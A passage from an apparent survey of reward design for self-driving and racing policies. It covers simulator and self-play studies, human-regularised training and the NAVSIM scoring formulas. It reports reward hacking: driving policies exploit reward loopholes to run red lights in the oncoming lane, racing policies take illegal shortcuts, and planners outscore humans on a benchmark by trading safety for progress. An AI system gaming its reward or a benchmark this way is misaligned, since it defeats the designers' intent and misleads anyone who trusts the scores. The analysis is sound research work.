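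It is unclear why Gigaflow, the system that Sisask and colleagues were trying to reproduce, hardly ever ran a red light, since as far as they can tell it modelled traffic lights in much the same way. Its network had about ten times as many parameters, but larger networks were more likely to find the exploit in Pan and colleagues' on-ramp task. That result would suggest Gigaflow should run more red lights, although it also trained on CARLA's own maps.

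Sisask and colleagues propose, but have not tested, an extra penalty for driving through a junction while its light is red, so that the detour no longer helps. If the penalty applied to any car in the junction on red, it would also punish a car that entered on green and is still clearing the junction. A policy might then learn to rush through on yellow.

### Stop signs without a penalty

The Tartu map uses the same kind of line for stop signs and yield signs. Yield signs are much more common in the city, so Sisask and colleagues treated every line as a yield line. They set no penalty for crossing one because they didn't want cars to stop when there was nobody to yield to. Stopping in that case therefore earns no reward and delays reaching the next waypoint.

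CARLA counted many stop-sign violations, and Sisask and colleagues watched 117 of them.

| What happened | Share |
|---|---|
| No other vehicle that the car needed to yield to | 62% |
| The car yielded, but stopped before or after the sign | 24% |
| The car did not stop and created a dangerous situation | 14% |

Whether these policies drive badly depends on which human standard is applied. The law requires a stop at a stop sign even on an empty road, so all 117 cases are offences. Someone who cares mainly about crashes would worry about the roughly 16 cases in the last row.

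The yielding that did occur probably came from the penalty for collisions, since the reward has no term for right of way. To find out whether the policy used the lines at all, Sisask and colleagues staged 63 encounters between two vehicles at junctions and roundabouts, then repeated them with the lines hidden from the policy. The yielding changed in only one. This is stronger evidence than watching recordings, because they altered a single input and compared the results. (How the policies' grasp of traffic rules compares with human driving is a wider question, which the next section takes up.)

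Rewarding a full stop is fairly easy. For example, CaRL ends the drive if a car crosses a stop line without first stopping. Yielding is much harder to reward, because whether a car should have waited depends on what the other vehicle was doing. Sisask and colleagues have not found a general algorithm that detects whether a vehicle yielded, and they suggest learning this behaviour from recorded human driving.

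### Corners that no real car could take

In early experiments for the same project, policies took sharp curves at speeds impossible on a real road. The fault was in the simulator, which let a car turn as sharply as the policy commanded at any speed. The reward for reaching waypoints was working as intended, since people want a car to reach its destination.

A tyre's grip limits the speed in a curve of radius $\rho$ to about

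$$v_{\max}=\sqrt{\mu g \rho},$$

where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction and $g$ is 9.81 m/s². For a curve with a radius of 15 m and a friction coefficient of 1, that is 12.1 m/s, or about 44 km/h. Without the limit, a simulated car could take the curve at 72 km/h and reach its next waypoint sooner.

Comfort penalties would not reliably prevent this. The final version of the reward deducts at most 0.01 points for each step of hard acceleration or cornering. At 72 km/h, a right-angle bend of this radius lasts about 12 steps, so the car loses at most 0.12 points, about half the reward for one waypoint.

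Sisask and colleagues corrected the physics and kept the waypoint reward. They gave each vehicle a random friction coefficient between 0.7 and 1.3, so a car that enters a turn too fast now runs wide. The policy can't observe the coefficient, so it has to leave a margin. In the example curve, the maximum cornering speed ranges from 37 to 50 km/h, depending on friction.

They also varied how strongly each car responds to steering and acceleration, again without giving the policy these values. Policies trained without this variation made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little. A policy can thus depend on quirks of its simulator without anyone noticing until it is tested elsewhere.

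### Racing etiquette

*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes GT Sophy, a policy for the PlayStation racing game Gran Turismo. Much of its reward was straightforward. According to the researchers, quoted by AIwire (2022), the policy was rewarded for progress around the track and penalized for going out of bounds, hitting a wall or losing traction.

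Contact with other cars was the difficult part. Some bumping is normal in racing, and human judges decide when to penalize it using what Scimex's *A robot can race faster than the world's best in Gran Turismo* calls "a set of loose rules". A reward function can penalize each collision, but *Fast and Daring Wins the Race* points out that drivers become timid if the penalty is too high and dangerous if it is too low.

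The problem became clear at an event in July 2021. GT Sophy set faster laps than some of the best human players when it drove alone, but its team lost to the human team, partly because of penalties from the judges. Peter Wurman, who led the project, told Gran Turismo's website that the project team had underestimated how hard it would be to get sportsmanship right. *Fast and Daring Wins the Race* describes the remedy, which was to penalise situations in which judges would usually blame the driver, such as hitting another car from behind.

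*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian et al., 2025) lists the reward terms of its baseline version of GT Sophy. One is a penalty for any contact with another car. Another penalizes contact estimated to be GT Sophy's fault, in proportion to the square of the difference in velocity. This penalty is 25 times as large for running into a car 10 m/s slower as for running into one 2 m/s slower.

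Ma and colleagues then tried to replace this hand-tuning. They gave a language model a short description of the goal, which asked the driver to win, obey the rules and show good sportsmanship. Their method repeats four times:

1. The language model writes ten candidate reward functions.
2. A filter keeps the five that best agree with earlier judgements of which driving was better.
3. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each of the five.
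4. A second model, which can also process video, compares the policies in pairs and picks the best.
5. A person watches the chosen policy and writes comments, which go to the language model for the next round.

Judging the results raised the same difficulty as writing the reward. Ma and colleagues used time in contact with other cars as a proxy for sportsmanship. They also had to count time off the track, because some policies gained places by taking illegal shortcuts. All 200 reward functions from the main runs had some penalty for leaving the track, so if the shortcuts came from those runs, the gain must sometimes have outweighed the penalty. Contact time is also a crude measure, because it includes collisions that other drivers cause.

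A policy counted as valid if its contact time and off-track time were each no higher than the highest among five GT Sophy policies. All ten runs with comments from a person ended with a valid policy, compared with three of ten when a language model wrote the comments. Having a person watch the policy made a large difference here, but that person was one of the researchers, and the test covered one car on one track.

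People do not fully agree on what good racing is either. Ma and colleagues asked ten people who knew the game which of two policies better matched the description, and any two of them agreed only about 79% of the time. No reward function could match all of these conflicting judgements.

### Four kinds of fault

Sorting these cases by cause helps a developer decide what to change.

- **Loophole.** Of the four kinds, only this one clearly counts as reward hacking. Waiting at green lights, passing red lights in the oncoming lane and taking shortcuts on the racetrack all belong here. The designer has to change the reward, and should then check that the change has not opened another gap.
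- **Missing incentive.** The reward has no term for something that people want. The Tartu policies had no reason to stop at an empty junction, and the nuPlan policies had too little reason to avoid a crash after finishing their route. More training can't supply what the reward leaves out, except where another term happens to encourage it, as the collision penalty probably did for yielding.
- **Simulator flaw.** The behaviour works only because the simulated world differs from the real one, as with the Tartu cars in sharp curves. Even a perfect reward would not help if the simulator reported that an impossible manoeuvre had succeeded.
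- **Mismatched rule definitions.** Training and testing define the same offence differently, as with most of the red-light violations. Before changing the policy, the developer has to decide which definition is right. In racing, the final definition lies with the judges, so a designer can only approximate it.

Some exploits don't fit neatly into one of the four kinds. The stop-sign violations come from a missing incentive, but CARLA records them because its rule differs from the one Sisask and colleagues chose. Roach's fixed lane changes fit none of the four because the reward required them, which makes them a case of reward shaping with a bad hint.

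### What inspection can miss

Inspectors find the behaviour they know to look for. Any driver would notice a car in the oncoming lane at a red light, but slowing by 1 m/s before a green light is harder to spot. Jaeger and colleagues might have mistaken it for caution if they had not already seen cars stand still before green lights.

Sisask and colleagues examined red-light and stop-sign violations that CARLA had flagged, so these samples could reveal only behaviour that CARLA counts as an offence. The percentages describe violations, so they don't give the chance that a policy will take the oncoming lane at a given red light.

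Published cases are an even more selective sample. Knox and colleagues suspected that designers close the worst loopholes before they publish. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern across machine learning, reporting that researchers seldom document surprising behaviour formally and mostly pass it on as anecdotes. The paper collects 26 such accounts, 16 of them newly recorded from the scientists involved. A driving team that abandons a reward after a week of strange results has little reason to write a paper about it, so nobody can estimate from the published cases how often driving rewards fail in this way.

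## Self-play policies compared with human drivers

The Tartu policies passed red lights in the oncoming lane because their reward had a gap. Even without such a gap, self-play can produce a policy that breaks no rules but drives badly among people. Copies of the policy drive the other cars during training, so it only has to learn habits that work with them.

### Conventions that fail with people

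Suppose a van and a small car meet at a gap between parked cars that is wide enough for only one of them, and the law doesn't say who goes first. Each driver either goes or waits. The table gives invented payoffs, with the van's listed first.

| | Car goes | Car waits |
|---|---|---|
| Van goes | −100, −100 | 10, 8 |
| Van waits | 8, 10 | 0, 0 |

If both go, they crash, and if both wait, nobody gets through. The two drivers average 9 points whether the van or the car goes first. An untrained policy that goes or waits with equal probability averages −20.5, whether it is paired with a copy of itself or with a person who always lets the van go first.

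Now suppose self-play happens to settle on "car first", but people in the town let the van go first. The trained policy's average return is 9 among copies of itself and −50 among people, because with people it crashes whenever it drives the car and gets stuck whenever it drives the van. Training has raised the return among copies by almost 30 points and lowered the return among people by the same amount.

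This is proxy failure even though the reward function exactly matches what people want, because the policy earned its rewards driving among copies of itself rather than human drivers. A larger crash penalty would not help, since copies that share any convention never crash into each other.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, note that nothing in self-play favours driving on the right over the left. They add that copies of a policy may drive closer together than human reaction times and comfort allow. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, cite similar mismatches in the cooperative card game Hanabi and the negotiation game Diplomacy, where self-play produced conventions that were consistent among copies but worked poorly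 with human partners.

A real driving policy responds to the other car, so a mismatch of conventions won't always cause a crash. The crash rate depends on how much the policy has learned to rely on other drivers behaving as it would.

### Gigaflow's 3 million kilometres

Gigaflow is the strongest evidence that self-play can produce a good driver without human data. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained its policy on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in under ten days on one eight-GPU machine.

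The reward has nine terms. The policy earns points for reaching waypoints and its destination, and loses them for collisions, leaving the road, uncomfortable acceleration, reversing and crossing a red light's stop line. Smaller terms cover lane position, forward speed and time. Each simulated driver gets its own random weights for these terms at the start of an episode. The policy receives the weights of the driver it controls as an input, but not those of other drivers. Some drivers are therefore cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic.

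Cusumano-Towner and colleagues made the traffic even harder by impairing some of the drivers. Up to 5% occasionally could not see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes braked sharply for no reason. They also limited red lights to ten seconds, because a policy that discounts future rewards could find it worthwhile to run a longer light.

All this teaches the policy not to count on cooperation, which should make a mismatch of conventions less dangerous, but it doesn't show which convention people use. In the van example, random weights would give the policy a reason to check that the van was waiting, but "car first" would still be as good as "van first".

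The best-known result is that a trained Gigaflow driver covered over 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare this with human rates of one police-reported crash per about 829,000 km for US drivers and one crash per 24,800 km in a narrower San Francisco sample. But they measured the 3 million km in self-play, with less noise than in training, more frequent control decisions, and weights that prioritized safety for every driver.

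The other drivers' settings probably matter a great deal, and the Gigaflow measurement surrounded every careful driver with other careful drivers. Sisask and colleagues, who also gave their Tartu drivers random weights, found that 49% of collisions involved a driver whose collision weight was below a tenth of the maximum. About 19% of pairs would include such a driver, so these pairs were about four times as likely to collide as the rest. The other driver's weight made little difference, so a careful driver has only a limited ability to avoid a careless one.

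Gigaflow also did well outside self-play, beating specialised policies on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax without training on any of them. In Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and its developers judged that it could have avoided five of them. They blamed the rest on other simulated cars or on scenes that began with the policy's car already in a collision, typically with a pedestrian. Each scene is under 100 m long, so Gigaflow had at least one avoidable collision per 880 km or so. The scenes contain merges, unprotected turns and sensor errors, so this isn't an everyday crash rate, but it shows that the 3 million km figure is a poor guide to how the policy drives among other traffic.

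The other cars in both nuPlan and Waymax followed versions of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), the car-following formula used in the on-ramp experiments, although the paper's abstract describes the recorded scenes as driving "amidst human drivers". In Waymax, these cars also kept to the paths that people had driven.

### Collision rates in unfamiliar traffic

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, tested whether more self-play makes a policy safer among other kinds of drivers. They took 1,000 busy scenes from Waymo's recordings and trained policies by self-play for up to 10¹¹ steps, roughly 320 years of driving. At intervals, they measured how often each policy caused a collision, both among copies of itself and in traffic controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM).

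| Reward | Collisions among copies | Collisions in IDM traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, collision and off-road terms only | Near zero at every checkpoint | About ten times higher, with no steady improvement |
| The same, plus terms such as comfort and lane alignment | Low | The same pattern, with a larger gap |

The right-hand curve suggests that most of the extra training didn't help the policy handle drivers unlike itself, even though the left-hand curve alone would suggest that it had nearly solved the task. Adding shaping terms to the reward didn't close the gap either.

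These curves don't refute Gigaflow's results, because Gigaflow trained for about ten times as many steps. Distelzweig and colleagues credit its random reward weights with narrowing the gap, but note that designers must then choose a range for the weights instead of exact values.

The benchmark's overall scores need more careful interpretation. A planner scores zero on a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. Otherwise, its score depends on comfort and lane-keeping. The table shows average scores out of 100 on the busy scenes.

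| Planner | Among self-play policies | IDM traffic | Log replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59.5 | 46.7 | 38.8 |
| Rule-based planner (PDM) | 29.1 | 24.0 | 20.6 |
| Imitation of recorded drivers (SMART) | 33.3 | 27.7 | 37.7 |

The self-play policy loses 22% of its score when it moves to IDM traffic, but the other two planners, which were not trained by self-play, lose 17%. Much of the drop therefore seems to come from IDM traffic being harder to drive in. The collision curves are better evidence of overfitting than the scores. The self-play policy also has the highest score in every column, so its dependence on copies of itself did not make it score below the other planners in other traffic. However, on 1,000 randomly chosen, mostly routine scenes, the rule-based planner beat it in all eight kinds of traffic tested.

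### Traffic rules that emerge in Tartu

Average scores don't show which human habits a policy has picked up. Sisask and colleagues checked for these habits one rule at a time, staging scenes on their map of Tartu and judging how the policy handled them.

| Situation | What the policy did |
|---|---|
| Starts in the wrong lane for a turn (128 scenes) | Changed lanes before turning in all but one |
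| Main-road and side-road cars on a collision course (63 scenes) | No collisions, but the main-road car gave way in 59% |
| Pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk (64 scenes) | Stopped in 39% |
| Pedestrian walking over the crosswalk (the same 64 scenes) | Stopped in 14%, passed behind in 71%, passed in front in 15% |

The policy learned to turn from the correct lane, but its timing was odd. It usually changed lanes early and gradually for right turns, but only one to three seconds before left turns.

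The junction result resembles the one with the van and the car. The copies never collided, so they succeeded by their own standard. But a person on the main road expects the car behind the stop line to wait, and in most of these scenes that car went first. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one scene, so the copies were evidently using some other cue to decide who went first. Because copies drove both cars, these scenes can't show whether a side-road copy would pull out in front of a person who kept coming.

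The policy's reliance on cooperation caused problems in CARLA. It sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle when there was an oncoming car. It and the oncoming car braked in time, but then neither made room, and the policy stayed blocked. Of 56 failures that Sisask and colleagues examined in Waymax, 11% happened because the policy moved into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it.

The crosswalk figures are harder to interpret. The reward has no term for letting pedestrians cross, and the policy isn't told which objects are pedestrians. Sisask and colleagues count passing behind a walking pedestrian as yielding, which gives a total yielding rate of 85%. Passing behind a pedestrian avoids a collision, but the policy still yields inconsistently, since it stops for 39% of the people waiting to cross.

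### Penalties for driving unlike people

If several conventions earn the same return, a little information about people can decide between them. Human-regularised self-play supplies it in two steps. Designers first train a reference policy $\tau$ to imitate recorded drivers. They then train the driving policy $\pi$ by self-play to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi)\right], \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_a \tau(a)\ln\frac{\tau(a)}{\pi(a)}.$$

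Here $r_t$ is the ordinary reward, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the imitation penalty. The second formula, the KL divergence, measures how differently the two policies act in the same situation. If the imitator brakes with probability 0.9, a policy that brakes half the time has a divergence of 0.37, and one that brakes 1% of the time has a divergence of 3.8.

In the van example, both conventions earn 9 points among copies, but only "car first" incurs a penalty. Even a small $\lambda$ can therefore move an undecided policy towards "van first" without reducing its reward. The penalty has to take effect before all the copies settle on "car first", because after that a copy that switches alone will crash or get stuck, and a small penalty won't outweigh that loss.

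The penalty compares actions and not occupancies, so it doesn't come with the theoretical guarantee of the occupancy bound.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky introduced this approach to driving in 2024 as human-regularised PPO, or HR-PPO (PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm). They used 30 minutes of human driving from 200 Waymo scenes and a reward of one point for reaching the goal. In self-play on those 200 scenes, agents trained with HR-PPO reached their goals 93% of the time and collided 3% of the time. The table gives percentages for 10,000 scenes the agents had not trained on.

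| Policy | Other traffic | Reached goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | Copies | 85.7 | 8.9 | 5.9 |
| HR-PPO | Copies | 86.7 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| Self-play alone | Log replay | 67.4 | 27.3 | 7.0 |
| HR-PPO | Log replay | 76.3 | 14.7 | 9.3 |
| Imitation alone | Log replay | 44.0 | 14.4 | 19.1 |

HR-PPO's penalty barely changed how well the policy drove among copies of itself, but it nearly halved collisions with replayed traffic. The policy still collided more than twice as often in replayed traffic as among copies of itself.

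HR-PPO also drove more like the recorded drivers. On the training scenes, its average distance from the path of a human driver heading for the same goal fell from 1.32 to 0.54. But its goal rate was about one percentage point lower, and it left the road slightly more often.

*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) replaced the small imitator with a large model of human driving that takes the whole scene as input. The policy receives extra reward for actions to which the model assigns high probability, along with a KL penalty. This penalty reverses HR-PPO's order of the two policies in the divergence, so it mainly discourages actions that people rarely take. HR-PPO's version mainly penalises a policy for ruling out actions that people do take.

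Chang and colleagues evaluated SPACeR mainly by the realism score of the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which measures how closely simulated cars match the recorded spread of speeds, gaps and road positions. SPACeR scored 0.741, against 0.710 for self-play alone and 0.716 for a human-regularised baseline. Its closest attempt at each recorded path was 4.1 m away on average, against 12.7 m for self-play alone. They also report that SPACeR had fewer collisions than two imitation models, which had rates of 17% and 6%.

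A policy that is rewarded only for reaching its goal, and disappears from the scene when it does, learns to accelerate unnaturally towards the goal. SPACeR therefore tested removing the goal reward altogether and found no loss of performance, so the human-likeness signal did not have to make the policy worse at its task. SPACeR's main drawback is that training needs the large model as well as the policy.

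### What thirty minutes of human data changes

In 2026 Cornelisse and colleagues returned to the small imitator with far more self-play, about 63 years, and varied the amount of human data. The reward was one point for reaching the goal and minus one for colliding or leaving the road. The table gives percentages from log replay on 10,000 new scenes. The "other collisions" column is total collisions minus those the policy caused.

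| Human data | Goal reached cleanly | Collisions caused | Other collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 10 minutes | 94.1 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 minutes | 96.8 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 3 hours | 97.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 30 hours | 97.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

Regularising the self-play policy with thirty minutes of human driving data cut the collisions it caused by two thirds. An imitation model trained on 52 days of driving had an at-fault collision rate of 1.6%, more than twice that of the regularised policy. Cornelisse and colleagues also report that the regularised policy drives more realistically. In one scene, it waits for the other cars to pass, while the policy trained without human data threads through narrow gaps.

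The share of scenes completed cleanly barely changed, however, because others hit the policy's car more often and it left the road more than twice as often. The road departures may come from the human data. HR-PPO's off-road rate also rose, and Cornelisse and Vinitsky found that replaying their recorded drivers' actions in the simulator took the car off the road over 12% of the time. Their trained policy did not pick up most of these errors, but it may have learned some.

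*TerraZero* (2026) objects more broadly that imitation penalties tie a policy to recorded driving and keep it from exploring other behavior. Human data may also be unnecessary if the simulated traffic is varied enough. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) trained a driver in Gigaflow's style, with random reward weights, and used it to teach a second policy that works from camera images. On HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator, the second policy scored 38.5 without having imitated human driving, nearly the same as the 38.1 scored by the best rival trained on human paths.

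### When unlike means worse

In practice, the realism score uses only part of its range from 0 to 1. On Distelzweig and colleagues' busy scenes, recorded human drivers scored 0.80 and random actions scored 0.41. IDM, which can only follow a lane and keep its distance, scored 0.67, above the plain self-play policy's 0.64, so a high score doesn't require much skill.

A more human-like policy can also be less safe. Distelzweig and colleagues trained one policy that can drive aggressively, normally or cautiously, depending on the weights it receives. The aggressive version stayed closest to the recorded paths, probably because its target speed was nearest to the average in the recordings, but it also collided most often. The cautious version collided slightly more often than the normal one, which Distelzweig and colleagues attribute to hesitation in dense traffic.

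The recordings are imperfect because people speed and misjudge gaps, and because sensor errors add behaviour that never happened. In Sisask and colleagues' Waymax results, the recorded drives broke the simulator's limits on physically possible motion 4.33% of the time, compared with 0.10% for the learned policies.

Log replay has a different bias, because replayed cars can't react. Suppose a recorded driver went down a street at 40 km/h with another car 11 m behind. If a policy takes that driver's place and slows to 30 km/h, perhaps to give a cyclist more room, the replayed car will hit it from behind four seconds later, whereas a real driver would have slowed down. This bias may explain why the regularised policies in the table above suffered more collisions that they hadn't caused, since a car that waits for others is more exposed to cars that can't react. It may also explain why the imitation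 planner did better in log replay than in the other two kinds of traffic.

Ignoring every collision in log replay would be a mistake, because some of them reveal a policy that depends on other cars making room, which replayed cars never do. Cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) do react, but only according to a formula.

A policy's differences from human driving matter most when other drivers have to predict what it will do. Leaving a larger gap than most people do rarely surprises anyone, but pulling out of a side road when a driver on the main road expects the car to wait is dangerous, even if every copy of the policy would have braked in that driver's place. The most direct test of such behaviour would be to repeat Tartu's 63 junction encounters in a driving simulator, with a person driving the other car.

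## Benchmark scores as training targets, and what human raters say

Putting a person in the other car would test a policy directly, but only one encounter at a time. To compare many planners (policies that output a path for the next few seconds), developers use benchmarks that score them by formula on thousands of short recorded scenes. Once teams also train on this score, it becomes a proxy reward and can fail like any other. On NAVSIM, one such benchmark, several planners from 2026 score higher than the human drivers in its recordings.

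### How NAVSIM scores four seconds of driving

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced the benchmark, which takes its scenes from nuPlan's recordings of city driving. In each scene, the planner receives sensor data, the car's speed and acceleration, and an instruction to go left, straight or right. It then outputs a path for the next four seconds, and a simple simulation drives the car along that path in log replay. The planner gets no new information during this time, so it can't correct a mistake.

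The score is called PDMS, after the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner that uses the same formula to choose among its own candidate paths:

$$\text{PDMS}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}.$$

Every term lies between 0 and 1, and most papers multiply the average over all scenes by 100.

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car hits a road user and 0.5 if it hits a static object. Some collisions don't count, such as those that happen while the car is standing still.
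- DAC (drivable-area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road.
- EP (ego progress) measures how far the car gets along its route.
- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if, at any moment, the car would soon hit another vehicle by holding its speed and heading.
- C (comfort) compares acceleration and jerk with fixed limits.

Progress has to be judged relative to traffic conditions, because 20 metres is a lot in a traffic jam and very little on an open road. NAVSIM divides the planner's distance by the distance that a version of the Predictive Driver Model, PDM-Closed, can cover without a collision or leaving the road. PDM-Closed finds this distance by searching through candidate paths, so the result is only an estimate of the safe maximum. The ratio can't exceed 1, so a planner gains nothing by going further than PDM-Closed. If PDM-Closed can cover less than 5 metres, NAVSIM discards low or negative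 progress scores.

*PlanWAM* (2026) instead describes progress as measured against the set of proposed paths. The same path could then receive different progress scores depending on the other paths in the set.

### Where the human driver loses points

The recorded human drivers score 94.8. Their average marks are 100 for collisions, 100 for staying on the road, 87.5 for progress, 100 for time to collision and 99.9 for comfort, which gives

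$$\frac{5\times 87.5+5\times 100+2\times 99.9}{12}\approx 94.8.$$

(For most planners, combining averages like this gives the wrong answer, because NAVSIM multiplies the terms scene by scene. It works here because the two multiplying terms are always 1.)

The human drivers fall 5.2 points short of a perfect score. Nearly all of that gap comes from progress, and only 0.02 points come from comfort. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning is Not Enough*, report slightly different human scores, with a total of 94.7, but the gap again comes almost entirely from progress.

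Suppose PDM-Closed could cover 40 metres in a scene, an average of 36 km/h, and the human driver covers 35, an average of 31.5 km/h. The driver loses 5.2 points for the shorter distance. A planner that covers the extra five metres without failing another check gains those points, and the formula allows no other sizeable gain over the human score.

The perfect safety marks are largely a result of how the benchmark chose its scenes. NAVSIM removed every scene in which the human path scored below 80, to filter out annotation errors and ensure that each remaining scene had an acceptable solution. This removed every scene in which the driver hit another road user or left the road, which gives a score of 0, or failed the time-to-collision check, which limits the score to 7/12, or 58. A scene could remain even if the driver covered only 52% of PDM-Closed's distance, since that is enough for a score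 of 80 when all the other marks are full.

Before NAVSIM's scenes were filtered, the human drivers averaged 91, and a car that kept its speed and heading averaged 79. NAVSIM also removed scenes in which this simple rule scored above 80, because they were too easy. On the remaining scenes, the human drivers average about 95 and the simple rule averages 22. The benchmark is therefore much harder for a naive planner than ordinary driving is, but its human average covers only scenes in which the human driver already scored well under the formula.

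PDMS multiplies some of its terms, so one collision with a road user removes all the points for a scene. This makes it look much stricter than the weighted sums in the audits described earlier, but the final score is an average over scenes, so high scores in other scenes can still offset a crash. A planner with full marks in every other scene would tie with the human drivers if it crashed in 5.2% of scenes, or once every 77 seconds of simulated driving.

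### Planners that outscore the recorded drivers

Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, present a planner called DriveSTA and compare it with published scores from other teams. They trained it roughly as follows:

1. Take the recorded human path in a scene and bend or stretch it smoothly, so that the car ends up somewhere else.
2. Simulate thousands of these altered paths against the recorded traffic and calculate the PDMS of each.
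3. Keep up to 32 clearly different paths that score at least 95 and have full marks for safety and comfort.
4. Train the planner to propose paths like these, and train a second part of it to predict their scores.

When driving, DriveSTA proposes 64 paths and takes the one with the highest predicted score. This makes PDMS a training target, even without reinforcement learning.

Of the other planners, DriveZero copies a reinforcement-learning policy that had access to hidden simulator information. FPD-Drive learns from a teacher model that was given the recorded future, using only the suggestions that pass a simulator's filter. ChainFlow-VLA learns to refine paths towards the recorded human one. Versions with names ending in "Scale" or "Pro" had more training data.

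| Driver | No collision | On road | Time to collision | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
| ChainFlow-VLA | 99.2 | 99.0 | 97.2 | 91.9 | 94.8 |
| DriveZero | 99.0 | 99.2 | 96.0 | 93.1 | 94.8 |
| FPD-Drive | 99.2 | 99.5 | 97.5 | 91.3 | 94.9 |
| DriveSTA | 99.2 | 99.2 | 96.8 | 92.9 | 95.1 |
| DriveZero-Scale | 99.2 | 99.4 | 97.3 | 92.5 | 95.3 |
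| FPD-Drive-Pro | 99.3 | 99.3 | 97.4 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
| DriveSTA-Scale | 99.3 | 99.1 | 97.4 | 93.4 | 95.6 |

(Simpler versions of DriveSTA and DriveSTA-Scale, without the final refinement of each path, scored 94.8 and 95.1.)

Every planner in the table does worse than the human drivers on all three safety measures and better on progress. Compared with the human drivers, DriveSTA-Scale gains about 2.5 points from progress and loses about 1.7 on everything else. If it kept its safety scores but made only as much progress as the human drivers, it would score roughly 93. Its collision score of 99.3 means it had an at-fault collision in at least 0.7% (about 85) of the 12,146 test scenes.

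Some of those collisions may count unfairly against the planner, because replayed cars can't react to it. NAVSIM uses a rule about fault to waive the penalty for some of them, but that rule doesn't account for how the other driver would have responded.

Rao and colleagues also report that, in 55% of the scenes for which they kept altered versions of the human path, at least one scored higher than the original. Across all the scenes with altered versions, the best one gained 4.65 points on average. Almost all the human paths that scored below 95 did so only because of progress.

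About 49% of the paths in the archive scored exactly 100 on PDMS, and 34% scored zero. These shares don't describe random driving, because the search concentrated on promising paths. But PDMS gives many different paths the same top score, so it can't rank them, although a passenger might strongly prefer one to another.

The winning margins also deserve some caution, because part of a lead of 0.8 points could be luck. Rao and colleagues trained each version once and reported its best result from several evaluations on the test scenes, choosing the best of 25 in one set of comparisons. Even without training on the test scenes, this favours the version that happened to suit them.

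### EPDMS and the filter for human violations

PDMS has no term for red lights or for driving on the wrong side of the road. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, describe NAVSIM's second version, whose extended score, EPDMS, covers both:

$$\text{EPDMS}=\text{NC}\cdot\text{DAC}\cdot\text{DDC}\cdot\text{TLC}\cdot\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{LK}+2\,\text{HC}+2\,\text{EC}}{16}.$$

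DDC covers driving direction, TLC traffic lights, and LK lane keeping. HC measures whether the planned motion is comfortable given the car's recent motion, and EC measures whether successive plans are consistent.

According to *CodeWAM* (2026), a car loses half its direction score if it travels at least 2 metres in an oncoming lane within a second, and the whole score at 6 metres, except at junctions. Taken literally, this rule lets a car drive along an oncoming lane at just under 7 km/h and keep its full direction score. The lane-keeping term penalises a car that stays more than half a metre from the centre of its route for two seconds, which is the kind of reward shaping that Knox and colleagues warned about.

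Human drivers break these rules too, sometimes for good reasons, such as crossing into the opposite lane to get past an obstacle. Cao and colleagues therefore added a filter. For each term $m$ in the formula, the score uses

$$\tilde m=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } m_{\text{human}}=0,\\ m_{\text{planner}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the human driver in a scene scored zero on a term, the planner gets full marks for it. This also protects planners from labelling errors, since a wrongly drawn lane or traffic light will usually count against the human as well.

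But the filter applies regardless of why the human broke the rule. Lian and colleagues show two recorded examples of bad human driving, one on the wrong side of the road in Singapore and one turning left against a traffic light in Las Vegas. If the human scored zero for running the red light, a planner could also run it without losing points, whether or not it had a reason to.

The filter also doesn't depend on how serious the planner's own violation is. Suppose a human driver travels 6 metres in the oncoming lane in one second to pass a parked van. The human's direction mark is zero, so a planner could stay in that lane for the full four seconds without losing direction marks. If the human had travelled only 4 metres in that second, the human's mark would be one half and the filter wouldn't excuse the planner.

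There is also a practical problem with comparing published results. *DriveFuture* (2026) separates scores that come from an earlier version of the evaluation code from those calculated after a correction to the filter. The difference matters for claims about human performance. Lian and colleagues give the human drivers an EPDMS of 90.3, with marks lost for lane keeping and comfort as well as progress. If the filter applied fully to every term, human drivers would lose almost nothing except for progress, and their score would be about

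$$\frac{5\times 87.4+11\times 100}{16}\approx 96.1.$$

The highest EPDMS that Rao and colleagues list for the same test scenes is 91.7, which is above the first human figure and well below the second.

### Training on EPDMS directly

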